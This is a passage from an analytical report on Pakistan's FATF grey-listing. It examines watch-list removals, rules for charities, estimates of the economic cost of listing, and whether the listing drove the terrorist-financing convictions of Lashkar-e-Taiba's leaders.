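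Pakistan described the removals as an effort to meet its obligations before the FATF's next assessment, according to Lokmat Times' *Pakistan removes thousands of names from terror watch list* (2020). After the Wall Street Journal had asked the government for comment, a Pakistani newspaper reported that names were removed because the list was full of dead people, Afghan nationals and entries with too little detail to trace anyone. An official also mentioned people whose crimes had nothing to do with terrorism, according to The Quint, an Indian news site.

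This explanation is plausible for most of the names. A bank cannot do much with an entry that matches thousands of customers, and people who should never have been listed got their accounts back. The figures in The Quint's article, 3,602 names still listed and 4,003 formally removed, total 7,605, almost exactly the 2018 peak, although its writer was unconvinced by the explanation and thought the numbers did not add up. The totals would not match as closely if Pakistan had added many new names in the meantime, but nothing in them suggests that thousands of names disappeared without a record.

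The more serious charge was that the removed names included "Zaka ur-Rehman", which is close to a known alias of Zakiur Rehman Lakhvi, LeT's operations chief. Castellum.AI said it could not confirm the match because the list has no dates of birth. It also said Lakhvi's full name was missing from the list, so Pakistan had either removed him or never listed him. But Pakistan enforces UN sanctions through separate orders, and Lakhvi is on the UN list, so his assets should have stayed frozen either way.

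The secrecy did more damage than the deletions. Because no reasons were published, foreign banks could not tell whether someone had been removed because he had died, been rehabilitated or been favoured, and people still on the list could not learn why they were there. The Quint said the list still included many Baloch names, from the province where the army is fighting separatists. The Human Rights Commission of Pakistan, an independent body, has long complained that the authorities use the list against peaceful activists.

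### The burden on charities

Because some charities were fronts for militant groups, Pakistan tightened the rules for all charities, and each of the four provinces passed a charities law in 2019. Charities now have to register with a provincial authority, keep their money in a bank, take larger donations through banking channels, report where their funds come from and publish or file annual accounts. The APG reported that Pakistan had classed 1,307 of about 16,700 non-profit organisations as high-risk, almost all of them in Punjab and Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, and had inspected 1,280 of the high-risk ones by January 2021.

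Officials planned to inspect the riskiest 8 per cent of charities first, which is a sensible way to find fronts, and the rest within one year in three provinces and two years in Punjab. The inspection teams in each district include police and intelligence officers, whose job is to "map, monitor, and inspect" charities and to see that no unregistered body operates. A visit from an intelligence officer gives a small women's group or legal-aid office a strong reason to avoid subjects the army dislikes. The APG's review graded the rules and the inspections but did not estimate how many honest charities closed or changed their work. Pakistan did strike off a large number of charities that it considered inactive.

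The number of inspections also does not show how many fronts the inspectors found. Pakistan's own risk assessment identified charities that had never registered, or had lost their registration, as a particular threat, and inspectors working from a list of registered charities would miss them. By October 2020 only about 2,700 organisations, roughly one in six, had joined the central register, and another 2,200 were in the process of joining.

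## What grey-listing costs an economy

Grey-listed countries face no official sanctions, and other countries may trade with them and lend to them as before. They can still suffer economically, according to *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (2023), a briefing from the U4 Helpdesk, an anti-corruption research service. The harm comes from banks, investors and lenders who choose to be more cautious, which makes it hard to measure. Estimates range from no detectable effect to more than 7 per cent of GDP. The best-known estimate for Pakistan, a loss of $38 billion, is probably the least reliable.

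### One payment through the chain

Suppose a retailer in Hamburg owes a towel maker in Faisalabad $200,000 for a shipment. The retailer's bank has no dealings with the towel maker's bank, so it sends the money through a correspondent bank, probably in New York, where the Pakistani bank keeps a dollar account. Normally, software at each bank checks the names on the payment against sanctions lists, finds no match and passes the money on without anyone looking at it.

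*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, describes what a grey-listing changes. Many banks build country-risk ratings into their software and typically update them when the FATF publishes its list. The software may then send a payment to a Pakistani towel exporter to an employee for review instead of processing it automatically. The employee might ask for the invoice, the shipping papers and the names of the exporter's owners. The exporter still gets its money, but late, and the bank has spent staff time on a payment that earns it a small fee.

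If this happens often, the correspondent bank may raise its charges or close the Pakistani bank's account. Bankers call closing accounts this way "de-risking", and they can do it without suspecting any particular customer. A small Pakistani bank that loses its last dollar correspondent has to send payments through a larger local rival, which adds another fee and more delay. Meanwhile the towel maker is borrowing to buy cotton, and its buyer may place the next order with a competitor in Bangladesh.

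The German bank in this example has less freedom than an American one. The European Union keeps its own list of high-risk countries, which largely follows the FATF's. EU law requires banks to make extra checks on business with the listed countries, and Pakistan was on the list from 2018 to 2023.

Grey-listing seems to reduce incoming payments most. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used monthly records for 2004 to 2014 from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. According to later papers' summaries, a grey-listed country received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments from the rest of the world, while the number it sent did not change consistently. The foreign bank sending money into a listed country has to worry about who receives it, which may explain the difference. The study counted payments, not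 their value, so the fall in value could be much smaller if banks mostly dropped small customers.

Investors and lenders may also treat the list as a warning about the whole country. In 2018 Dawn predicted that rating agencies would mark down Pakistani banks and that foreign banks would leave the country or charge more for loans. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, doubt that the signal is so strong. A head of compliance told them that banks also consult American, European, British and UN lists. Firms that sell screening services to banks mostly supply information about named people and their associates, which is far more precise than a label on a country of 200 million. Banks must show regulators that their software includes the FATF list, but Case-Ruchala and Nance suspect that this is a formality.

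Banks can also react to the weaknesses that led to a listing, whether or not the FATF publishes the listing. The Basel Institute on Governance, which ranks countries by money-laundering risk, raised Pakistan's risk score sharply after the APG's evaluation came out in October 2019, when Pakistan had been on the grey list for 16 months.

### What the cross-country studies find

The early studies found little effect. Robert Kudrle (2009) studied 38 tax havens between 2000 and 2007 and found no systematic effect on their share of offshore banking. Balakina and colleagues, using annual data for 126 countries, found no consistent effect on total bank flows. Annual figures can hide a sharp fall in one quarter followed by a recovery in the next.

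Julia Morse (2019) used quarterly data and reported that listing cut the money foreigners held in a country's banks by around 15 per cent. Her result became the main statistical support for the idea that markets enforce the FATF's rules. Case-Ruchala and Nance reran her analysis and found that the model dropped every observation that lacked a figure for any control variable, such as inflation or public debt. This left only 10 of the 47 countries listed in the period, and for some of them the remaining data covered only quarters on the list, which made a before-and-after comparison impossible.

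Removing the control variables barely changed the estimate for the 10 countries. Adding the other 37 then shrank the estimated fall from about 15 per cent to about 3, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study also found no effect on foreign purchases of shares and bonds, although investors can sell those in a day. This is good evidence against a 15 per cent fall but weaker evidence that nothing happened, because the margin of error on the larger sample runs from a fall of about 6 per cent to a rise of about 1 per cent, and the comparison no longer adjusts for other changes in each economy.

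*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021), gives the largest estimate. It covers up to 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, with 28 listed countries in the main regression. To account for other influences on capital flows, Kida and Paetzold built 2,842 candidate control variables from data such as American interest rates, commodity prices, reserves and credit ratings. They used double-selection lasso, a machine-learning method, to select those that best predicted either capital inflows or grey-listing. With these held constant, inflows were lower by 7.6 per cent of GDP in the quarters around a listing, with a margin of error from 4.6 to 10.5. Direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows such as bank loans each fell by about 3 per cent of GDP.

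The estimate drops to 4.8 per cent if the window covers only one quarter on each side of the announcement, and rises to 8.2 per cent if it covers four. Longer windows give slow investors time to react, but they also include more unrelated events. The quarters that count as "grey-listed" make up only 0.7 per cent of the data.

Lagarda and Verastegui used the same method on 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the list, and got a much smaller figure, a fall in capital inflows of up to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. They then followed each country for about a year on either side of the FATF's announcement and tested for a sudden break at that date, a design that doesn't rely on choosing the right control variables. Inflows dropped by 1.2 to 1.4 per cent of quarterly GDP. To check that FATF meetings did not simply coincide with bad quarters, they reassigned each listing to other FATF meeting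 dates 500 times. The false dates produced breaks close to zero, and the break at the real dates lay far outside their range.

| Study | Countries (listed) | Period | Measure | Effect of listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collin and colleagues | SWIFT network | 2004–2014 | Number of payments received | Down 7–10% |
| Morse | 39 (10) | 2010–2015 | Bank liabilities to foreigners | Down about 15% |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance | Morse's data, with all 47 listed countries | 2010–2015 | The same | Down about 3%, not significant |
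| Kida and Paetzold | 81 (28) | 2000–2017 | Capital inflows | Down 7.6% of GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | 86 (45) | 2000–2024 | Capital inflows | Down 1.2–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

The gap between the last two rows is probably due partly to how each study handled world events. Kida and Paetzold controlled for conditions specific to each year, while Lagarda and Verastegui did so for each quarter. This matters because the FATF lists countries in batches. It listed 23 in February 2010 alone, just after the global financial crisis, and a control for the whole of 2010 may not remove everything unusual about that quarter. Kida and Paetzold also counted the FATF's harsher 2000–2006 list of "non-cooperative" countries as grey-listing. The 2026 estimate is the better guide for a recent listing, mainly because it held under two different study designs.

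The FATF lists states with weak institutions, which investors avoid anyway, so all these studies have to separate the effect of listing from the effect of those weaknesses. Comparing a country before and after listing removes the effect of any constant weakness, but not the effect of a crisis that hits in the same few months, as one did in Pakistan.

A fall in capital inflows also does not reduce GDP by the same amount. If foreigners buy fewer Pakistani bonds, the country has fewer dollars and may have to cut imports or borrow elsewhere. Some of the money may still arrive by other routes. Kida and Paetzold looked for it in the unexplained part of the balance of payments and found only a slight rise. Lagarda and Verastegui warn that their own data miss money-transfer businesses and cryptocurrency. In Pakistan the obvious route is hawala, and grey-listing could push honest customers towards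 the brokers the action plan was meant to suppress.

### What the averages would mean for Pakistan

Pakistan's GDP was roughly $285 billion in the 2018/19 financial year, which began on 1 July and was almost exactly the country's first year on the grey list. If the estimate of 7.6 per cent of GDP had held for that whole year, Pakistan would have lost more than $21 billion of inflows.

This is hard to square with the accounts in the IMF's *Request for an Extended Arrangement Under the Extended Fund Facility* (2019), the staff report on Pakistan's 2019 loan. They show a net inflow of investment and loans of $14.3 billion in the year before the listing and a projected $10.7 billion for the year after, a fall of $3.6 billion. The second figure was raised by emergency money from Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and China, about $7.2 billion by May 2019. Without that money, the fall is nearly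 $11 billion, or just under 4 per cent of GDP, from all causes in a crisis year. The comparison is rough, since these are net flows and Kida and Paetzold measured gross ones. They also estimate that a listing cuts direct investment by 3 per cent of GDP, but Pakistan was receiving far less than that to begin with, and the IMF expected 0.6 per cent for 2018/19.

Lagarda and Verastegui's 2026 estimates fit Pakistan better. They show larger falls in inflows for developing countries than for rich ones, and smaller falls for countries that trade little or restrict capital movements. Pakistan is a developing country, but it exports little for its size and controls capital fairly tightly, so its loss probably lies somewhere in the middle. The estimates would imply that it lost about $1 billion of inflows if the effect lasted one quarter, and about $7 billion if it lasted a year. The headline cost,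 about 1 per cent of annual GDP, appears to count only one quarter's effect, so it is closer to a minimum than to the total cost of four years on the list.

They also find that only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost flows come back when a country leaves the list, perhaps because banks are slower to open correspondent accounts than to close them. Pakistan is a poor test of this because it left the list in October 2022, a few months after devastating floods and during another shortage of foreign currency.

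### The $38 billion figure

Pakistani discussions of the cost usually start from an estimate of $38 billion, which comes from *Bearing the Cost of Global Politics*, a February 2021 paper by the economist Naafey Sardar for Tabadlab, an Islamabad think tank. Rana (2021), in *FATF grey-listing caused '$38b losses'*, reported that Sardar used the synthetic control method. This method builds a weighted average of other countries' economies that tracked Pakistan's before 2008, and treats the gap between that average and Pakistan's actual economy after 2008 as the effect of the FATF.

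Business Recorder's *How much FATF grey-listing cost Pakistan's economy?* puts the losses at $3.8 billion in 2008, about $10 billion over the next three years, $13.4 billion from 2012 to 2015 and $1.5 billion in 2016. Pakistan did slightly better than the mix in 2017 and 2018, then lost $10.3 billion in 2019.

The method's weakness is that it attributes to the FATF everything that went wrong in Pakistan after 2008 and did not go equally wrong in the comparison countries. In 2008 Pakistan was running out of foreign currency, and it took an IMF loan that November. In the summer of 2010 floods covered about a fifth of the country, and 2010 has the second-largest annual loss in the study, $6 billion. The floods are a better objection than Rana's, which was that Pakistan wasn't on the list in 2010 and 2011. Rana's objection is not quite right, because the FATF gave Pakistan an action plan in June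 2010.

The last three years of the estimate have a similar problem. Sardar read the good years of 2017 and 2018 as a recovery from the first listing, and the bad year of 2019 as the cost of the second. The IMF's staff attributed both to large budget deficits, low interest rates and an overvalued rupee, which produced a consumer boom that ended when the dollars ran out. By the time of the 2019 report, the central bank had raised interest rates by 6.5 percentage points and the rupee had lost about a quarter of its value. Lower consumption accounted for $6.5 billion of the 2019 loss, and consumption would have fallen even without the listing.

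The breakdown of the $38 billion total is also odd. Grey-listing affects an economy through payments and foreign money, so most of the damage should appear there first. But exports account for $4.5 billion of the total and foreign direct investment for $3.6 billion, together about a fifth. Most of the rest is household and government consumption. Lost exports can reduce consumption because workers lose wages, but they are unlikely to reduce it by several times the original loss.

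Sardar told Asia Times that his findings were "indisputable" and his method standard. Economists use the method widely, but it works best for a single clear shock, and Rana reported that even according to the paper, other events around a listing can distort the result. The paper also notes that its estimated loss for 2019 matched the government's estimate. Shah Mahmood Qureshi, then foreign minister, had said that year that the listing could cost Pakistan $10 billion annually. The match proves little, because anyone who blamed the FATF for most of that year's slump would arrive at a similar number.

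### The crisis that was already under way

Pakistan's shortage of foreign currency began well before the listing. The current account deficit, roughly the amount by which a country's payments abroad exceed its earnings there, grew from 1.7 per cent of GDP in 2015/16 to 6.3 per cent in 2017/18. The central bank's reserves fell from $18.1 billion to $9.8 billion over the same two years, as it sold dollars to hold up the rupee. When the listing took effect, the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, wrote that it would add to the problems of an already struggling economy.

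The IMF's staff called the deterioration "largely due to homemade factors" and added that higher oil prices and "more limited capital flows" had made it worse. If the grey-listing did measurable harm in its first year, part of it should appear in those capital flows. But the staff attributed the weakest flow, foreign direct investment, to uncertainty about the economy and the government's delay in dealing with it.

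Remittances, the money Pakistanis abroad send home, are a useful check because they pass through the same correspondent banks as the towel payment. They grew by 10.4 per cent in the first eleven months on the list. Some of that growth may be money that moved from hawala brokers into banks during the crackdown, and a weaker rupee made each dollar sent home worth more. Even so, it seems unlikely that banks were blocking ordinary payments to Pakistan on a large scale.

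The dollar value of exports grew by 12.6 per cent in the year before the listing and was expected to grow by 0.2 per cent in the year after, although the cheaper rupee should have helped. The staff blamed lower export prices and long-standing problems such as weak institutions. Slow payments and extra bank charges may also have contributed, and the trade totals cannot rule that out.

Separating the effect of the listing from that of the crisis would require a country with the same deficits and overvalued currency that the FATF did not list, and a close match is hard to find. The nearest comparison is Pakistan's own earlier listing, which suggests that the country could still raise money while listed. The Daily Times pointed out that between 2012 and 2015 Pakistan went through an IMF programme and sold $5 billion of bonds abroad, though the programme ran from 2013 to 2016 and more than half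 of it came after Pakistan had left the list. For part of the earlier listing, Pakistan was on the FATF's harsher Public Statement, not just the grey list.

Grey-listing probably cost Pakistan some inflows, most likely a few billion dollars. It made a crisis harder to manage but did not cause it.

### The IMF loan and the black list

Grey-listing did not stop Pakistan from borrowing from the IMF, which approved a loan of about $6 billion on 3 July 2019, a year after the listing. The core of the programme was higher taxes, a market exchange rate and higher energy prices. Controls on money laundering and terrorist financing were lower on the list of reforms. David Lipton, who chaired the board meeting, cited them, along with fighting corruption, as a way to attract private investment.

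The structure of the loan gave those controls more weight than that suggests. Pakistan received only about $1 billion immediately, and the rest depended on eight reviews over 39 months. The loan was also meant to bring in more than $38 billion (unrelated to Sardar's figure) from other lenders, mainly friendly governments and development banks. The IMF needs to see that a borrower will have enough money from all sources to cover its payments abroad. *Pakistan*, an analysis by the Belgian export credit insurer Credendo, warned that a FATF blacklisting could reduce capital inflows and so endanger the IMF's financing. BNN Bloomberg reported a similar warning from the IMF itself.

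The timing made this a real danger. IMF staff finished their talks for the first review three weeks after the FATF's ultimatum of October 2019, and the IMF's *First Review Under the Extended Arrangement Under the Extended Fund Facility* (2019) went to its board on 19 December, two months before the FATF's deadline. Pakistan had very little to fall back on. In May 2019 its reserves covered 1.7 months of imports, and its central bank owed other central banks and Pakistani banks about $16 billion more than it held in reserves.

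A blacklisting would have made the extra checks on the towel payment mandatory, whereas under the grey list each bank can decide whether a Pakistani exporter is worth the trouble. Many banks would probably have stopped dealing with Pakistan to save the expense. Ahmed and Chohan, in *The faulty logic of FATF (Part I)*, thought that Pakistan would survive a blacklisting but expected trouble for its banks, foreign investment, IMF talks and remittances. Remittances were worth 6.5 per cent of GDP, more than ten times as much as foreign direct investment.

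Nobody can reliably estimate what blacklisting would cost Pakistan, because there are no good precedents. Iran and North Korea are the only countries against which the FATF has called for counter-measures, and both were already under heavy sanctions for other reasons. Asia Times reported that Foreign Minister Shah Mahmood Qureshi's ministry was trying to calculate the annual cost.

Officials may fear the lists regardless of the evidence. Case-Ruchala and Nance quote an earlier interview in which a German finance ministry official insisted that the lists were critical because countries feared financial harm. The official replied "It's simply believed" when the interviewer asked for an example of a country that had suffered such harm.

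## Whether the listing caused the crackdown

Pakistan convicted LeT's leaders while it was on the grey list, but it was also borrowing from the IMF, repairing relations with Washington and recovering from an exchange of air strikes with India. Nobody can observe what Pakistan would have done without the listing, so the evidence on causes is indirect. It consists of dates, the charges prosecutors chose, the men they did not prosecute and the behaviour of other listed states. It suggests that the listing was the main reason for the convictions of 2020–2022, but only one of several reasons for the mass detentions of March 2019.

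### Arrests and verdicts against the FATF's calendar

Critics often accuse Pakistan of acting against militants just before each FATF meeting. Husain Haqqani wrote in *Pakistan Remains in the UN Terror Financing Grey Zone* (2020) that high-profile cases usually began shortly before a meeting, and that the state released militant leaders once the threat of sanctions had eased. Haqqani is a former Pakistani ambassador to Washington and a long-standing critic of the army.

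Some of the steps the government could take alone fit this description. In February 2018 it issued its ordinance and took over JuD's charities within two weeks of the plenary's decision. In September 2020, a month before another plenary, it announced it had frozen 964 properties of banned groups. But other large steps came just after meetings that had gone badly. The government issued its sanctions order ten days after the FATF's statement of February 2019, and the Punjab police opened their 23 cases against JuD's leaders 12 days after the FATF recorded that Pakistan had missed two deadlines. A government that only wanted to look busy would have waited until nearer the next review.

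The table shows the number of weeks between each of the eight best-known verdicts against LeT's leaders and the FATF's next decision on Pakistan. The verdicts do not cluster before FATF meetings.

| Verdict | Convicted | Weeks to the next FATF decision |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February 2020 | Saeed, Iqbal | 1 |
| 28 August 2020 | Iqbal, Bhuttavi, Makki | 8 |
| 19 November 2020 | Saeed | 14 |
| 24 December 2020 | Saeed | 9 |
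| 8 January 2021 | Lakhvi | 7 |
| 3 April 2021 | Iqbal, Makki and four others | 12 |
| 7 April 2022 | Saeed | 10 |
| May 2022 | Mir | About 5 |

On average, the eight verdicts came a little over eight weeks before the next FATF meeting. The FATF normally meets about every 17 weeks, so verdicts issued at random times would average between eight and nine. The sample is small and leaves out many cases against lesser figures, but only Saeed's first conviction looks timed for a meeting. The Lahore High Court acquitted all six men in the ambulance case on 12 October 2021, nine days before a plenary at which Pakistan needed results against senior leaders. That timing is hard to explain if the verdicts were staged for the FATF.

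The timing of the convictions matches the FATF's pressure much more closely over years than over weeks. From 2001, Pakistan repeatedly detained Saeed without convicting him. Then its courts delivered all eight verdicts in 27 months. The first came four months after the FATF's ultimatum of October 2019, and the last came a month before the FATF declared both plans substantially complete. This pattern is what one would expect if the listing caused the convictions, but several other things changed in Pakistan in 2019 that could also have produced it.

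### Three pressures in one month

The dates alone cannot establish whether Pakistan acted because of the FATF or because of other outside pressure, since both were present in the summer of 2019. On 21 June the FATF criticised Pakistan for missing its deadlines. On 3 July the IMF approved its loan, and the Punjab police registered the cases against JuD the same day. Officers arrested Saeed on 17 July, five days before Prime Minister Imran Khan met President Trump at the White House. Trump claimed the arrest resulted from two years of American pressure.

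The United States was also pressing Pakistan. In January 2018 it suspended most security aid, and that September the Pentagon cancelled a further $300 million. But no court tried a LeT leader for another year and a half, so the loss of aid was not enough by itself. American interest in Pakistan fell sharply after US troops left Afghanistan in August 2021, yet courts convicted Saeed again in April 2022 and Mir in May. Washington had wanted Mir for years and may well have asked for him, so his conviction is weak evidence against an American role. The United States had also proposed the listing, so the FATF's effect was partly American pressure that other governments could join.

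The IMF loan made the FATF's threat of a blacklisting more frightening, but it did not give Pakistan a separate motive for the convictions. The IMF programme stalled from December 2019 to March 2021, and five of the eight verdicts fell in that gap. Pakistan wanted the programme back, but the dispute was largely over taxes and electricity prices, and a conviction in Lahore would not have settled it.

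The Pulwama bombing of 14 February 2019, which JeM claimed, is the best rival explanation for one part of the crackdown, the arrests that soon followed. On 26 February Indian aircraft bombed what India called a JeM training camp near Balakot, inside Pakistan, and Pakistan retaliated the next day. Within a week of that, the interior ministry announced the first 44 arrests, including that of Azhar's brother Abdul Rauf. The FATF had also criticised Pakistan in the same fortnight, but fear of another air strike would have been a more urgent reason to make arrests. Pulwama explains much less of the later crackdown. If it had driven the trials, JeM's leaders should have been the main defendants, but the leaders who went to prison belonged to LeT.

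### The army's view of the groups

Some change in Pakistan came before the listing. The government put Saeed under house arrest in January 2017, and the army's spokesman defended this as a policy decision in the national interest. That September the foreign minister, Khawaja Asif, told an audience in New York that Saeed and others like him were liabilities, and asked for time to get rid of them. General Qamar Javed Bajwa, who led the army from 2016 to 2022, wanted calmer relations with India. The two armies renewed their ceasefire in Kashmir in February 2021, and the next month Bajwa spoke publicly of burying the past.

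If the army had already lost interest in LeT, it would have given up little by jailing the group's leaders. Observers might then have credited the listing with a decision the generals had already made. This objection is serious, and it is hard to test from outside because the army does not publish its deliberations.

Pakistan's treatment of LeT's leaders counts against the idea that the army's changing view would have led to trials without the listing. The state released Saeed in November 2017, before the listing, and JuD-affiliated candidates ran in the July 2018 election. Pakistan seemed to be steering the movement into politics rather than court. If the army only wanted quiet, it did not need prosecutions, since house arrest had been enough to take Saeed out of public life in 2017. In August 2019 India revoked the autonomy of its part of Kashmir, which gave Pakistan its strongest reason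 in years to let the groups loose, but Saeed's trial still went ahead. The listing explains why the trials took place, and the army probably permitted them because its view was changing.

The army has said something similar. When the FATF declared the action plans substantially complete in June 2022, the army's spokesman credited a "core cell" at army headquarters with steering the national effort. The army would not have set up this cell unless it cared about the result, but that does not show it wanted the militant groups gone.

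### The kind of charge

The charges Pakistan brought are better evidence that the listing caused the crackdown than the dates are. India and the United States wanted Pakistan to punish the men behind the Mumbai attacks, the IMF wanted taxes and reserves, and an army that wanted quiet needed only silence from the groups. The FATF asked for convictions of UN-listed persons for terrorist financing, with sentences heavy enough to deter, and Pakistan delivered almost exactly that. It convicted Lakhvi of terrorist financing over a dispensary but did not advance the Mumbai trial.

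The case of Sajid Mir is similar. In June 2021 the FATF said that the only item still open concerned senior leaders and commanders. Mir was one of them. Pakistan convicted him of terrorist financing without telling its public, and closed the item a month later. A government trying to satisfy its voters or India would have announced the verdict, so the conviction seems to have been meant for a small group of foreign officials.

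Pakistan's earlier listing supports the same conclusion. From 2012 to 2014 it was on the harsher Public Statement, and no LeT leader went to prison for terrorist financing. The country, the groups and the stigma were much the same in both rounds, although relations with Washington were better in the first. The larger difference was that the 2010 plan required laws while the 2018 plan required prosecutions, and listing led to convictions only once they were a condition of removal.

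Pakistani investigators could follow money when they wanted to, so lack of skill does not explain the delay. *Pakistan declares Masood Azhar fugitive ahead of FATF meet* (Ranjan, 2026) reports that the Federal Investigation Agency's "Red Book" of wanted terrorists lists six men accused of financing the Mumbai attacks, along with the sums. These range from 70,000 rupees, for the internet telephone lines the gunmen used to speak to their handlers, to 2.1 million. The total is about 3 million rupees.

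### What officials said about their motives

Pakistani officials gave two accounts of the crackdown, often together. In March 2019 they said the detentions were long planned and not a response to Indian anger. A month later Imran Khan told foreign journalists that his government was disarming militias for the country's own sake, and added that Pakistan could not afford a blacklisting. Any government would tell its own public that it was acting for the country's sake. The admission about the blacklist is more credible because it was awkward for a prime minister who denied acting under pressure.

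The prosecutions continued after the danger of blacklisting had passed. In October 2020 Hammad Azhar, the minister in charge of the FATF effort, said that the FATF had acknowledged that "any blacklisting is off the table now", Dawn reported. Six of the eight verdicts came later. Some of those were in old cases already moving through the courts, but the cases against Lakhvi and Mir were new. So the government must have wanted to get off the grey list as well as avoid the black list, even though the measurable cost of staying on the grey list was fairly small.

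Dawn also reported that the FATF let countries skip the October 2020 review because of the pandemic. Panama, Uganda, Nicaragua and three others skipped it, while Pakistan and six others asked to be assessed. A government stalling for time would have accepted the delay, although Pakistan may have wanted credit for laws that parliament had passed only weeks before.

### Saeed in prison, Azhar at large

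The action plan covered LeT and JeM, and both groups' leaders were on the UN sanctions list by May 2019. Pakistan jailed most of LeT's senior leaders but has not arrested JeM's leader, Masood Azhar, since the grey-listing began.

Around the beginning of March 2019, Foreign Minister Qureshi told CNN that Azhar was in Pakistan and too ill to leave his house. Pakistan now maintains that he crossed into Afghanistan that May, according to The New Indian Express' *Taliban denies Pakistan’s claim that India’s most-wanted terrorist Masood Azhar is hiding* (2026). The UN listed him the same month. If Pakistan's account is true, he left just as the duty to freeze his assets began, and after one of the largest round-ups of militants in years. He may have recovered, or Qureshi may have exaggerated the illness, but either way the police had known where to find him.

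The legal steps against Azhar came later. In January 2021 an anti-terrorism court in Gujranwala issued a warrant for his arrest in a terrorist-financing case, and the same year the Federal Investigation Agency first offered a reward. The New Indian Express also reports that a Pakistani court convicted him in his absence in 2021, but gives no court or sentence. The lack of publicity is a reason to doubt this, since Pakistan's last open FATF item concerned senior leaders and a conviction would have helped the government. However, Pakistan kept quiet about Mir as well. According to Singh, the 2026 Red Book lists cases against Azhar in Gujranwala, Multan and Lahore and treats him as a fugitive.

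The Taliban's denial does not settle where Azhar is. In September 2026 a senior official in Kabul said that Azhar was not in Afghanistan, and a spokesman said that Pakistan had never formally raised the matter. Pakistani media had reported in September 2022 that Islamabad had written to Kabul asking for his arrest, so the two accounts conflict unless the letter did not count as a formal request. *India to sharpen offensive against Pak at FATF* (Nanjappa, 2026) quotes Indian officials who think that Pakistan's good relations with the Taliban used to help it hide Azhar, and that their recent fighting has exposed the story. But the Taliban had already denied hosting him in 2022, before the relationship collapsed. They would probably deny it even if it were true, since they promised the United States in 2020 not to shelter groups that threaten other countries.

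The higher reward of September 2026 means little. It rose by 40 per cent, but prices in Pakistan have risen by much more since 2021, so it is worth less in real terms than the old one. It is roughly $25,000, against the $10 million that the United States offered over Saeed. The increase may also have been partly routine, because it came in a new edition of the Red Book, which grew from 1,330 names in 2021 to 1,804. *Ahead Of FATF Plenary, Pakistan Raises JeM Chief Masood Azhar's Bounty* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Indian officials doubted that the new entries amounted to real action.

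The pressure reached Saeed but not Azhar, and the reason is unclear. Azhar may have been abroad, which would make the comparison worthless, but the police had at least two months in 2019 to arrest him. Lack of evidence is not a good explanation either, because prosecutors had enough to open cases in three cities.

Fear is a more plausible explanation. Militants linked to JeM tried to kill President Musharraf in December 2003, and some JeM members later joined the Pakistani Taliban. LeT has mostly left the Pakistani state alone, so arresting its leaders carried less risk. The army may also have valued JeM more in Kashmir, as Indian officials maintain, and either motive would have led to the same result.

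The United States also took more interest in LeT than in Azhar's group. Six of the people LeT's gunmen killed in Mumbai were American, and Washington offered rewards for information about Saeed, Makki and Mir but not about Azhar. The FATF's plan treated the two groups equally, but the outcome matched American priorities, which is the best evidence that the United States affected which men went to prison.

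The FATF also allowed this difference. It asked for proof that Pakistan was pursuing senior leaders, but not every leader, and in 2022 it accepted action against LeT's leaders as sufficient. Once Pakistan was off the list, it had little reason to go further. Nanjappa reports that India therefore built its October 2026 campaign around Azhar, arguing that there had been at least some perceived action against Saeed. Indian officials had earlier called Saeed's arrest an eyewash. The campaign does not seem to have worked. The US Treasury's notice on the October plenary, carried by Newsroom America, lists four countries leaving the grey list and none joining it.

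### What the lists do to other states

Research on many countries can show whether Pakistan's response was typical. The main work is by the political scientist Julia Morse, who argues that once foreign banks grow wary of a listed country, its own banks and firms lobby the government to comply, a process she calls market enforcement. Morse (2019) concluded in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that listing had significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing.

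She gave the numbers in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center on her later book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*. She compared how long listed and unlisted countries took to adopt a strong law after the FATF's current listing process began in 2010. In 2009 about 20 per cent of the countries that the FATF never listed had such a law, while none of the countries it later listed did. After sixty months, almost all listed countries had adopted one, compared with about a quarter of unlisted countries. Listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt one. Germany and Brazil, which the FATF did not list, were slower than some poor countries that it did list.

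A gap that large is hard to explain without the listing, since the listed countries started further behind. Part of the gap exists because a country normally cannot leave the list until it has passed the law, but that requirement is how the listing applies pressure, so it does not make the comparison flawed.

Morse's result is weak evidence about Pakistan's second listing, because the country's terrorist-financing offence was already largely compliant by 2018. Her findings fit the laws that Pakistan passed by 2014, and perhaps the burst of legislation in 2020, but she did not count prosecutions, so a country could be a success in her data without trying anyone.

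Her mechanism is also hard to see in Pakistan. In the Philippines, she said, foreign bank lending barely moved at first, then dropped steeply as the country stayed on the list and risked being moved to a worse one, and the remittance industry pressed for reform. Pakistan's remittances grew in its first year on the list. Case-Ruchala and Nance question whether markets enforce compliance at all. A simpler mechanism is possible, in which a government acts because it expects a loss, whether or not the loss occurs.

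It is much less certain whether any of this reduces terrorism. Morse told her UCLA audience that countries with comprehensive laws go on to have fewer and less deadly attacks, but that she could not call this causal, because a government already worried about terrorism may pass the law and also take many other measures. Insight Threat Intel's *Greylisted and Red Flags* (2025), a summary of doctoral research from Canada, found that terrorism was still increasing three years after a listing, a result that was statistically significant in seven of eight models. It used Morse's listing data, extended to 2018, and a regression suited to counts that vary widely between countries. This result is biased in the opposite direction, because the FATF tends to list countries where terrorism is already a problem. The data also end in 2018, the year Pakistan's second plan began, so they mostly cover older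 plans that asked for laws.

Reform on paper is common outside Pakistan too. According to *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024), 96 per cent of states are compliant or largely compliant with the FATF's requirement to criminalise money laundering. Yet leaked files showed HSBC's Swiss bankers helping clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities, and in field experiments banks often failed to screen suspicious customers as the law required, with wealthy countries among the worst. Pakistan was therefore fairly ordinary before 2018 in having a sound law that prosecutors hardly used, but the FATF's later request for convictions was unusual.

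## What the militant groups did during and after the listing

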